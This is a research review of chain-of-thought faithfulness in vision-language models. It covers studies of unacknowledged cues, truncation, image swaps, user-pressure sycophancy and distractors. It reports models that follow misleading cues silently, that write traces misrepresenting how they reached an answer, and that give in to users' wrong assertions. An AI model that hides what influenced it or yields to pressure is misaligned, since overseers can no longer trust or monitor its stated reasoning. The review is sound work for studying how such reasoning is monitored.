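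The size of the accuracy gap doesn't explain the contrast between the two data sets either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar gaps on both, but 70% of its traces on one contained a statement of reliance on the cue, while none of its CelebA traces did. Many CelebA traces mentioned the person's gender, but never as a reason for the hair colour.

Those traces may have been right not to mention gender. If the women labelled "not blond" happen to have lighter hair than the men, a gap could arise on CelebA even though gender played no part. The gaps here are small, and VLM-R1's runs in the opposite direction. The photographs are also unpaired, so there are no before-and-after answers to show which traces gender affected. A rate of 0% is clearly a failure only if gender determined some of the answers, and these data are not enough to establish that it did.

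A deeper problem with the explanation is that nobody measured reasonableness separately. The researchers inferred which cues seem reasonable from their own sense of the task, after seeing which ones the models mentioned. They concede in their limitations section that they have no theory of why the rates differ.

Text-only results are mixed. Zaman and Srivastava found that small models mentioned a professor's suggestion much more often than the same answer in metadata, as the explanation would predict. Young expected models to acknowledge metadata and hints that exploit the grading system least often, but the lowest rates were for consistency hints (35.5%) and suggestions from a person (53.9%). The models he tested acknowledged hints involving unethically obtained information more often than suggestions from a person. It is hard to see why relying on such information would seem more reasonable,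 though the information may well be more conspicuous.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, come closer to separating how reasonable a cue is to follow from how explicit it is. They gave 15 text-only models information about a user's preferences, such as a liberal or conservative outlook. The explicit version summarised the preference in prose, and the implicit version contained the raw emails, notes or browsing history from which a model could infer it. Tailoring an answer to the preference should be about equally reasonable in both cases, but when an answer followed the preference, every model was more likely to state its decision to follow it if the cue was explicit.

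The implicit cues were also somewhat harder to read, so Gema and colleagues had eleven of the models rate the clarity of each cue and estimated the difference between explicit and implicit cues at equal clarity. The difference was still 13 to 14 percentage points, so explicitness appears to matter even when reasonableness and clarity are about the same.

The rate of stated reliance was also lower for every model, by 8 to 77 points, when the same text came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Models may learn in training that they should respond to a user's words but not to a tool's output. That would be reasonable in a way, but it would make disclosure depend on who supplied the information rather than on whether it is relevant to the question.

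All of these rates depend on an LLM judge, and Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4.1's labels against human ones. When Zaman and Srivastava compared a smaller model's labels with their own, the two matched 80% of the time, which is easy to achieve when most traces don't mention the hint. Only 36% of the traces the model flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did. In Young's study, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 text-only cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Errors like these are unlikely to produce the contrast between 0% on CelebA and 70% or more on Waterbirds, but they could easily distort smaller differences between cues.

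### Reasoning towards one answer and giving another

A trace that omits a cue can still show that something went wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to look for "inconsistent" traces, in which a model reasons towards one answer and then gives another. In one trace, the model noted that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer, without ever mentioning the cue. In another, the model argued against the hinted answer but gave it anyway, explaining that it had to follow the hint.

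Inconsistent traces were more common when the cue opposed the correct answer. In these traces, the models trained with reinforcement learning often mentioned relying on a text cue, so a reader could see why the answer had changed. The other models usually changed their answer without explanation. For the man at the bus, an unexplained trace might describe him stepping down onto the pavement and then conclude that he is boarding. A reader would have good reason to distrust the answer but would not learn that the crowd had caused the change.

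The researchers propose using inconsistency as a warning sign, though they have not tested this in a practical monitoring system. It would miss many cases because inconsistency was much rarer with visual cues, which the models also mention least. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* describes a related problem with misleading text hints. The short traces of instruction-tuned models revealed conflicts with the picture. Reasoning-trained models referred to the hints more often, but their longer, more fluent traces could look grounded in the picture while the answer followed the text.

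### Naming a cue and following it anyway

*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that names a misleading cue is better able to resist it. For each response, it records whether the model chose the wrong option that the cue endorsed and whether the trace acknowledged the cue, which gives four possible outcomes. The paper calls following the cue a targeted error, and calls that error a silent failure if the trace names no cue at all.

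The main experiment used pictures of coloured polygons. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple, but called it red after the researchers added marks endorsing "red" to the image. They selected 50 scenes that the model answered correctly without a cue. They compared its responses when only the image contained a misleading mark with its responses when a text hint endorsed the same wrong option.

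| Outcome | Image mark only | Image mark and text hint |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, acknowledged | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, unacknowledged | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, acknowledged | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, unacknowledged | 3 | 1 |

Adding the text raised the number of targeted errors from 44 to 49 and cut the number of silent ones from 40 to 6. Counting only silent errors would suggest a large improvement, even though the model was wrong slightly more often. The increase of 10 percentage points is uncertain. Its 95% interval is 2 to 18, but the interval includes zero after correction for all the comparisons in the study. Even if errors did not increase, counting only silent ones would be misleading, because the number of traces that acknowledged a cue rose from 7 to 43 while resistance did not improve.

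The experiment does not show that acknowledging a cue makes a model more likely to follow it. A text hint strengthens the overall push towards the wrong answer and is also easier to mention than a mark in a picture, and either effect could occur without the other.

Counting any mention as an acknowledgment also hides how rarely the traces mentioned the visual cue. Of the 49 errors with both cues present, 35 traces mentioned only the text, three only the image mark, five both and six neither. By that count, 43 traces would qualify as disclosing a cue, although only eight mentioned the mark. The model may not have recognised the mark as a mark. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not ask it to identify one, so they cannot tell whether it failed to perceive the mark or perceived it and did not report it. The mark alone had changed 44 correct answers to the endorsed wrong one, so it clearly affected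 the computation, but a model can respond to a feature without being able to describe it.

The pattern varied across models and tasks. The researchers repeated the comparison with three other models and with everyday photographs from COCO in which they recoloured objects. They used an LLM judge to label the acknowledgments and checked it against human annotators.

| Task and model | Matched scenes | Targeted errors: mark only → both cues | Silent failures: mark only → both cues |
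|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| COCO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| COCO, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| COCO, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| COCO, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

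Errors increased in all eight rows, but silent failures fell in only three. Silent failures increased for every model on the recoloured photographs, so the drop from 40 to 6 does not hold generally. An acknowledgment also reveals little about whether the model followed the cue. The clearest example is Qwen3.5-9B on the polygons with both cues present, where all 48 traces acknowledged a cue and the model followed it in half of them.

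Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried to reduce silent failures with an "evidence-first" prompt, which asks the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, silent failures by Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 6 to 0, but it still made 39 errors. On 65 COCO scenes, its errors rose from 54 to 62, and its silent failures rose by at least 13. Across twelve model-task combinations, errors increased in seven, decreased in three and stayed the same in two.

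Gema and colleagues had similarly mixed results with a text-only instruction to attribute relevant information to its source. The instruction narrowed the difference between user messages and tool outputs for seven of the 15 models, but for four of those seven, this was mainly because unstated reliance on the user's messages increased.

Results from smaller runs with commercial models varied widely between tasks. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna followed them on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style or visual similarity and never acknowledged them. It followed them in none of 48 cases with recoloured photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the cues on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and acknowledged them every time. The samples are too small and the procedures too different to rank the models, but the results show that small open-weight models are not the only ones that follow cues without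 acknowledging them.

### Is an omission always unfaithful?

When a trace leaves out a cue that changed the answer, the studies so far treat the omission as evidence that the trace is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava object that such a trace may only be incomplete. They also argue that a hint can act through the reasoning in the trace without being mentioned there. The trace would then accurately describe the argument that produced the answer but omit what prompted the argument.

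To test this, they separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that a model gives the hinted answer after reading input *x* and trace *c*. The model writes trace *c* for the original input *x*, and trace *c*ₕ for the input with the hint, *x*ₕ. Then

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

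Researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the trace the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by keeping the original input but substituting the trace the model wrote with the hint present. In the bus example, a researcher would show the model the photograph without the crowd, along with the trace it wrote when the crowd was there. If that trace made "board" more likely, the crowd would have had an indirect effect.

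Zaman and Srivastava used only traces that did not mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect, which passes through the trace, was significantly above zero for all three of their small models on all three data sets. The direct effect was generally larger when the answer was in metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, traces written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the model followed the hint despite its trace.

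They also applied two other faithfulness tests to traces that had failed the hint test. One replaces the trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces passed this test, and up to 60% did for one small Llama model. The other test makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. At least half of that Llama model's eligible traces passed, but this test is lenient, since a trace passes if any one of its steps affects the answer.

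Barez and colleagues reply that a faithful trace must disclose every factor critical to the answer, though it need not describe the whole computation. A hint that changes the answer is critical by any ordinary standard. They accept that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is still dangerous when people rely on traces in medicine or law.

A chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, as well as omit the cue that influenced it. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The trace looked like an ordinary derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. The trace left out the hint and presented 0.8 as a step towards finding the answer.

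Both sides agree on most of the facts, and much of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava show that a trace omitting the hint can still help produce the answer. That matters for judging whether the stated steps affected the answer, but it is little help in judging whether the crowd did, because the trace omits the crowd either way. Their finding does mean that when a VLM doesn't mention a thicker box, the omission rate alone can't show whether the box influenced the trace or the trace had no part in the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested only text models, so their results don't show how often visual cues affect answers through the trace.

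### Breaking a stated rule

The objection is weaker when a trace states a rule and the answer breaks it, because that is a contradiction rather than an omission. Nemitz and colleagues tested for such contradictions by asking for a colour threshold. An answer follows the rule if it names the colour when the colour covers at least the stated share of the drawing, and says "white" when it covers less. They used line drawings of 220 objects and 25 abstract shapes, with colour covering 0% to 100% of the area. Some objects had their usual colour and others an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. They tested five VLMs and had 173 people judge 90 drawings each.

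The models' answers depended heavily on whether the drawing showed an object with a usual colour. When a drawing had no colour at all, four of the five models named the object's usual colour in 15–25% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did. When the usual colour covered only 20% of an object, all five models named that colour more than half the time, while about 70% of the human answers were still "white". On abstract shapes, which have no usual colour, the models answered much as people did.

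Drawings of objects contain more ink than simple shapes, so Nemitz and colleagues repeated the comparison at matched levels of non-white area. The models still broke their rules 5 to 32 percentage points more often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes. People broke theirs about 2 points less often for objects, but this difference was not significant. The models' answers therefore depended partly on an object's familiar colour, which a rule about pixel coverage leaves out.

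The paper's subtitle, "Humans Follow Introspective Rules, VLMs Don't", is harder to defend. Near 50% coverage, people's answers matched their stated thresholds only about 30% of the time. The figure rises above 80% if the threshold is inferred from their answers, but anyone who answers consistently will do well by that standard. People do overestimate coloured areas, but only by 10–20% according to the research that Nemitz and colleagues cite, which is too little to fully explain the gap between a stated 60% and an actual 33%.

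The same explanation could apply to some of the models, because GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B also overestimated the coloured area. Only GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated it closely. The contrast between objects and shapes is better evidence, because a general tendency to overestimate would affect both.

The stated rules also varied with the drawings. With a drawing in view, Qwen3.5-9B gave a threshold of about 30% when the object was uncoloured and over 60% when it was fully coloured. GPT-5's threshold changed much less. People stated an average of 60% before seeing the drawings and 52% afterwards. A model whose threshold changes with the picture is probably working it out when asked, so the threshold may not describe any rule the model was using before.

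## Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Checking whether a reasoning trace mentions a spurious attribute, such as a crowd in the image, doesn't show whether the trace affects the answer. To test for that effect, researchers change the trace, or change the image while the model is still writing, and check whether the answer changes.

Lanham and colleagues (2023) established the main tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a study of text-only models answering multiple-choice questions. They cut reasoning traces short and asked for an immediate answer, and they inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same in both tests, the trace probably did little to produce it. They also reworded traces and replaced them with strings of dots, to check whether traces help because of their exact phrasing or because longer outputs give a model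 more computation. Rewording made little difference to accuracy and the dots did not help, so neither explanation held up. How much answers depended on the trace varied a lot between tasks, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended on it less.

Images make these tests harder to interpret. The model still has the image when researchers cut or edit its reasoning trace, so its answer may stay the same because it got the answer from the image again.

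### Stopping the trace early

In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied truncation to 18 VLMs, 12 instruction-tuned and six reasoning-trained. Each model wrote a full trace for questions about mathematical diagrams, physics problems and school science. The researchers then cut the trace after each step, added the word "Answer:", and recorded the probability of each option letter. For the man at the bus, this would give the probability of "board" before the first sentence and after each one.

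Models often favoured their eventual answer before the trace began or within its first few steps, which the researchers call early commitment. When the final answer was correct, the probability of the correct option rose over the trace. When it was wrong, that probability fell, while the probability of the chosen option stayed high or rose. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because the researchers sorted the traces by whether the final answer was correct. How early the two groups separated is more informative, because they would have stayed mixed for longer if later steps often corrected mistakes.

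When reasoning traces were truncated, the reasoning-trained models' accuracy on the mathematical diagrams rose steadily as they received more of the trace, but the instruction-tuned models' accuracy barely changed. On the school science questions, most models were already accurate with very little of the trace, and the rest of the trace added almost nothing.

To measure how often reasoning corrects mistakes, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues compare each model's answer without a trace to its answer after one:

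net gain = (wrong answers corrected / answers wrong at first) − (right answers overturned / answers right at first)

Net gain is the share of wrong answers that writing a trace corrects minus the share of right answers it overturns, and it can be positive even when accuracy falls. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 120 right without a trace. If writing a trace corrects 24 of the 80 wrong answers (30%) and overturns 12 of the 120 right ones (10%), the net gain is 0.20 and accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. If the model had started with 180 right answers, the same rates would correct 6 answers and overturn 18, so accuracy would fall from 90% to 84% with the same net gain.

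The reasoning-trained models had larger net gains overall, especially the Qwen3-VL ones. Their gains were highest when the text stated most of the problem, and shrank as more of the information was in the diagram. This suggests that their traces help more with working through a written description than with correcting a misread picture. The instruction-tuned models showed the opposite trend, with small gains that grew as the problems became more visual. However, reasoning-trained models have learned to answer after a long trace, so they may perform unusually badly when made to answer immediately, which would inflate their net gain.

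Models can lose very little accuracy when their reasoning trace is suppressed entirely. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested five models that other teams had made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. They filled the space for reasoning with an uninformative sentence, then asked for the answer. Across 25 combinations of model and spatial-reasoning data set, accuracy fell in 12, rose in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest loss was 2.25 percentage points. The largest gain, 6.15 points, came on questions that take several steps of spatial reasoning, where a trace ought to be most useful.

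The traces did make the models more confident. Zhao and colleagues measured the entropy of the answer, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible outputs. Entropy was higher without the trace in all 20 reported comparisons. For the model Video-R1 on one data set, it rose from 0.15 to 4.13, although accuracy changed by only a third of a percentage point. These results show that the models rarely needed the traces, but the traces may still have affected individual answers, since average accuracy can hide changes in both directions.

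### Writing errors into the trace

Zhao and colleagues also started the reasoning trace with a false statement and let the model continue. In a separate condition, they put a false caption before the question, such as one that described the wrong side of an object as facing the camera.

Both changes lowered accuracy substantially in the open-weight models. Accuracy partly recovered when the false opening ended with "But I think" or the false caption ended by admitting it might be wrong. True openings and captions raised accuracy, and adding a disclaimer lowered it again. The models seem to have responded to how confident the text sounded without reliably checking it against the picture. Commercial models made the same kinds of error but were less affected by the false text, and they more often flagged it as misleading in their traces.

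A language model then judged whether each trace's conclusion matched the final answer. Zhao and colleagues call this match "faithfulness", though they acknowledge that this is weaker than the usual meaning. "Consistency" is a better name. The judging seems reliable, since three different judges all agreed on 92.3% of responses in one data set.

In many of the cases where a model answered correctly after a false opening, its trace supported the wrong option, so the trace's conclusion clearly did not determine the answer. The models that best withstood false openings also contradicted their traces most often, even when nobody had tampered with the traces. Part of their robustness therefore came from disregarding what they had written, which makes their traces a poor guide to their answers. False captions caused fewer contradictions, because models that answered correctly had usually dismissed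 the caption in the trace as well.

Reinforcement learning may make a model's written reasoning less consistent with its answers. In Zhao and colleagues' own training runs, accuracy rose with more steps while consistency declined. Adding a reward for consistency brought traces and answers back into agreement, but combining that reward with training on misleading examples risked pushing the model towards shortcuts. A model could also earn the reward by choosing an answer first and writing a trace to match, so the reward does not ensure that the reasoning drives the answer.

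### Changing the picture halfway through

Reasoning traces often contain remarks such as "let me check the figure again". *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that writes this actually checks. It uses 800 pairs of similar images, mostly diagrams and charts, where the same question has a different correct answer for each image. After a model reasons about one image, the researchers replace that image with the other, add a sentence like "Wait, let me check the image again" to the end of the trace, and let the model continue.

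The table shows how often models answered correctly for the new image, both when they saw it from the start and when they saw it only after the trace.

| Model | Instruction-tuned: from the start | Instruction-tuned: after the trace | Thinking version: from the start | Thinking version: after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% | 46.6% | 76.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% | 61.8% | 84.9% | 36.6% |
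| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1% | 61.3% | 88.8% | 34.1% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 63.3% | 29.0% | 79.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi-VL | 48.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 27.4% |

All 15 models in the study did worse after the swap. The thinking versions lost between 1.1 and 2.7 times as many percentage points as their instruction-tuned counterparts, and larger models were no less affected than smaller ones.

This is strong evidence that the trace can drive the answer. Once the first image is gone, the only record of it is the text the model wrote, so if the model still gives the answer that fitted the first image, that answer must have come from the text. The effect also grew with the amount of text. The accuracy of the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B fell steadily from 88.8% with none of its earlier trace to 34.1% with all of it.

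This is compatible with the finding that suppressing traces reduces accuracy only slightly, because a model may follow a trace even when it doesn't need one. The experiments also differ, since Zhao and colleagues inserted a short false opening, whereas Shi and colleagues left the model with its own complete argument, including a conclusion.

The models could read the new image when the user asked them in a new message to look again. The same Qwen3-VL-235B model then scored 85.4%, and the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 36.6% to 67.5%. A model's own remark about checking did not lead to the same kind of check, so the remark alone is poor evidence of a second look. In ordinary use the image doesn't change, so trusting an earlier reading is reasonable. The experiment doesn't measure how often a model that announces a second look would catch its own misreading of an unchanged image.

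Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next token a model generates. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B, the attention score for the image rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own remark, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. The user's request produced the bigger increase, but the final scores were close. Two layers later they were almost identical, at 1.20 and 1.21. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain accuracies of 34.1% and 85.4%. A new message from the user may also lead the model to restart the problem instead of continuing its old argument.

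Attention plays some part. After the swap, doubling the weight on the image raised the accuracy of the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B from 36.6% to 54.8%, recovering a little under half of the accuracy it had lost.

### Giving in to the user

A user who insists on a wrong answer can also change what a model writes. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied this in five commercial and open-weight models, using 462 questions on analogue clocks, pathology images, competition mathematics with figures (MathVision), and photographs paired with questions about racial stereotypes. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly without pressure.

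The user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways: simply stating it, presenting it as a belief, expressing total conviction, claiming to be an expert, or reporting that everyone else agreed. This assertion came with the question in the single-turn version and after the model had answered in the multi-turn version. The bare statement "The answer is …" was the most effective overall, and GPT-5.4-Mini followed it 78.9% of the time in the single-turn version. Expressing total conviction was usually among the least effective.

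A panel of language models labelled separately whether each trace and each final answer gave in to the user. Human annotators' labels closely matched the panel's. The table gives the average rates over the five kinds of pressure.

| Model | Single-turn: trace | Single-turn: answer | Multi-turn: trace | Multi-turn: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 44.1% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5% | 40.1% | 52.1% | 51.2% |
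| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.9% | 17.0% | 23.5% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 61.4% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37.1% | 36.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% |

The two rates are nearly the same everywhere. In at most 0.5% of any model's responses, the trace resisted the user but the answer gave in. The reverse, where the trace gave in but the answer was correct, reached 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the single-turn version and was rarer for the other models.

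Part of this agreement comes from how the traces and answers are labeled. The same judge sees the trace and the answer together and labels both. The judge also labels a trace as giving in if it reaches the correct answer and then switches to the user's answer without new visual evidence, so the trace and the final answer match even though the reasoning before the switch was sound.

Matching labels can't show whether the trace or the answer came first, so Islam and colleagues tested this directly. For questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, they kept the image and the user's remark, replaced the trace with the one the model had written without pressure, and had the model produce only a final answer. This was possible with three of the five models.

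On MathVision, models returned to the correct answer in 79.2% of 144 cases. The rate was 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 93.9% for Grok 4.2, but only 50.0% for GPT-5.4-Mini. The 144 cases come from about 29 combinations of model and question, each tested under five kinds of pressure, so the effective sample is smaller than 144. On the pathology images, models returned to the correct answer in only 31.4% of 102 cases.

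Islam and colleagues suggest that the answer follows the trace when a problem needs a long derivation, and much less when the model can answer directly. This fits the results for truncated traces, where mathematics also depended more on the trace than school science did. But two data sets are not enough to establish it, and they differ in other ways. For instance, the pathology questions are all yes-or-no, while MathVision's have several options. GPT-5.4-Mini's results also complicate this explanation, because half the time the model had its own correct derivation available and still gave the user's answer.

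### The reasoning or just the answer?

A restored trace usually states the answer as well as the reasoning, so the model may simply repeat that answer. In the bus example, "he is facing the pavement with one foot already down, so he is getting off" contains two observations and a conclusion. If the model then answers "get off", we can't tell whether it used the observations or repeated the conclusion.

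To isolate the effect of the written text, Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 photographs with recoloured objects in which misleading cues pushed Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the wrong colour. They then placed different texts before the final answer, keeping the photograph and the cues the same.

| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The trace the model wrote with the cues present | 3 |
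| The trace it wrote without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it gave without the cues | 38 |
| The trace it wrote without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

Supplying only the answer worked better than supplying the whole trace, and supplying the trace without the answer barely helped. The supplied answer was the model's own earlier one, which was sometimes wrong, but the model repeated it all 50 times. A researcher who tried only the full trace would have seen accuracy rise from 3 to 30 and might have concluded that good reasoning caused the improvement.

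These results don't show that reasoning never matters. In a question about colour, the key observation is the answer, so removing "the bus is red" leaves mostly generic advice about how to look at the picture. Removing the result of a mathematical derivation would still leave many informative steps. Rahimiakbar and colleagues also ran the full set of controls on only one model and one task, and they did not try a trace from a different picture or meaningless text of the same length.

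Supplying a trace written without cues improved accuracy in nine of 12 comparisons among open-weight models and made no difference in the other three. It helped in six of seven comparisons with commercial models, but GPT-6 Luna's correct answers about coloured polygons fell from 17 to 11 out of 46.

The same doubt applies to the 79.2% recovery on MathVision, because Islam and colleagues report no test with the answer alone or with the answer removed. The pathology results offer some evidence against pure copying. The restored traces there had also led to correct answers, yet the models sided with the user more than two-thirds of the time, so they evidently don't always adopt a supplied answer. Copying could still explain most of the recovery in mathematics. A better test would stop each derivation one step before its result, or change the result and leave the steps intact.

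The same question applies to the image swaps, because the retained trace includes the model's first answer. Accuracy was already falling when Shi and colleagues kept only part of the trace, which suggests that the earlier steps had their own influence. This evidence is not conclusive, because long traces often state a tentative answer well before the end.

### Traces that dwell on the wrong object

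*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) examines which objects a model mentions in its trace. Its data set, Idis, consists of pictures with up to four distracting objects added, and the model is asked for the category of the main object. In one case, a tyre was added to a picture of a ray (the fish). Qwen3-VL-8B noted in its trace that the tyre was more prominent and answered "vehicle".

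Adding objects lowered accuracy and changed the content of the traces, but didn't make them much longer. Bae and colleagues had a language model list the attributes in each trace and calculated the share that belonged to distractors. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was above 97% when that share was below 20%, and close to zero when it was above 50%.

The relationship could be this strong even if writing about the tyre did not cause the wrong answer. A large tyre in the picture could separately lead the model to write about tyres and to answer "vehicle", and the distractor share did rise with the distractor's size. The model might also have arrived at "vehicle" early and then mentioned the tyre to support that answer. The counting method also contributes to the relationship, because category names such as "vehicle" count as attributes. Naming the wrong category while arguing for it therefore raises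 a trace's distractor share.

The researchers therefore let the model write its trace, then blocked the final answer from attending to the words about distractors. Accuracy improved when they did this, and fell when they blocked the words about the main object. Unlike the correlation, this shows that words in the trace affect the answer. However, the blocked words can include category names, so it is unclear whether the model was using the described evidence or the suggested answer. Bae and colleagues also point out that information from a blocked word may already have spread to other parts of the trace.

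They also told models to base their reasoning only on the main object's own features. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points on Idis and by 1.8 to 4.0 points on Waterbirds, and the models mentioned distractors less in their traces. This is weaker evidence than the blocking experiment, because the instruction could have changed how the models processed the picture as well as what they wrote.

### Unnatural text and hidden causes

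Balasubramanian and colleagues object that edited traces are unusual input, but this applies to some edits more than others. An inserted error is text the model might never have written. A truncated trace is in the model's own words but stops where the model would have continued. The restored traces in the pressure experiment are also in the model's own words, but they don't address a user's remark that the model would normally have addressed.

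Shi and colleagues tested part of this objection. Their models made remarks about checking in 87% to 97% of ordinary responses, although the instruction-tuned models needed a prompt to do so. When the researchers swapped the image at one of these remarks without inserting a sentence, the thinking versions did about as badly as before. The instruction-tuned versions did worse than before, with Qwen3-VL-8B falling from 46.6% to 34.9%. The inserted sentence therefore did not cause the poor results, although the swap itself is still unnatural.

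Balasubramanian and colleagues' other objection is that a hidden factor may influence both the trace and the answer, such as an early inclination towards "board" that the crowd produces before the model writes anything. This is a serious problem for evidence that only compares traces with answers, such as the distractor shares and the matching rates of giving in. It is much less of a problem when researchers replace the trace and keep everything else the same, because replacing the trace should not change the hidden factor.

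Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for something like this shared cause in text-only models by comparing the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after a reasoning trace. The overlap was considerable, and deleting the shared features lowered the probability of the direct answer far more than deleting random ones. But the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of this effect. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

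Wang and colleagues treat a large effect as evidence that the trace is faithful. A large effect does suggest that the trace and the direct answer draw on the same features. But if those features produce the answer even when the model writes no trace, the effect can't show that writing the trace influenced the answer.

Replacing the trace can also give misleading results if either the picture or the text alone is enough to produce the answer. Suppose a model chooses "board" with the following probabilities.

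| | Trace written with the crowd present | Trace written without the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| **Photograph with the crowd** | 80% | 75% |
| **Photograph without the crowd** | 75% | 30% |

If researchers replace the trace for the crowded photograph, the probability drops by only 5 points and the trace looks irrelevant, but if they make the reverse replacement for the empty photograph, it rises by 45 points and the trace looks decisive. A study that ran only one of these tests would miss this difference.

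## Do a trace's statements about the image match the image?

Many papers on vision-language models call a reasoning trace "faithful" when its statements about the image are true. That property is visual grounding, and it is easier to measure than faithfulness because a judge needs only the trace and the image. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) defends the choice as practical, since researchers can check statements against the image but can't access the internal processes that would show how a model reached its answer. The paper also assumes that a model whose reasoning is grounded will tend to behave consistently with that reasoning.

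Grounding, meaning that a trace's statements match the image, is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. In an example from one annotation study, a trace counts five particles in solution A and four in solution B, then concludes that A has more. The annotation marks one of the counts as wrong. If the model reached its answer by comparing those counts, the trace is still faithful. Now suppose a trace correctly describes a bus, its open door and the man in front of it, but the model answers "board" because of a hint in the question. That trace is unfaithful because its statements about the image, though true, didn't determine the answer.

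A statement can be true of the image without coming from it. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models given a question without its image describe an image from which their chosen answer would follow, and that these descriptions look no different from those written with a real image. If such a description happens to match the real image, it will pass a grounding check. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for these cases by comparing a model's responses with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as a proxy because the output alone can't show whether the model used the image it was given. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) therefore combines grounding checks with changes to the visual evidence, and argues that neither is enough alone.

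### Checking each sentence against the picture

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measured grounding sentence by sentence in four 7-billion-parameter models trained for reasoning. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image. It then labels each sentence of the trace as perception, which describes something visible, or reasoning, which draws an inference. "Others are walking towards the bus" is perception, and "so he is about to board" is reasoning. The judge checks only the perception sentences against the image, which gives

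ungrounded rate = perception sentences that misdescribe the image / all perception sentences

The paper calls this the "Unfaithful Perception Rate".

Two of the researchers checked the judge on 300 traces, counting the perception sentences and the ungrounded sentences in each. The intraclass correlation between the judge's counts and theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.93 for perception sentences and 0.69 for ungrounded ones. On science questions, the correlation for ungrounded sentences was only 0.56, below the 0.6 they consider acceptable. The counts can match even if the judge and the researchers marked different sentences as ungrounded.

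Uppaal and colleagues repair a trace by having another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, find the first ungrounded sentence. They tell the VLM that the sentence is wrong and ask for a corrected version, allowing up to three attempts. The VLM then continues the trace from there, and the process repeats.

| Model and benchmark | Ungrounded rate: before → after | Accuracy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
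| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
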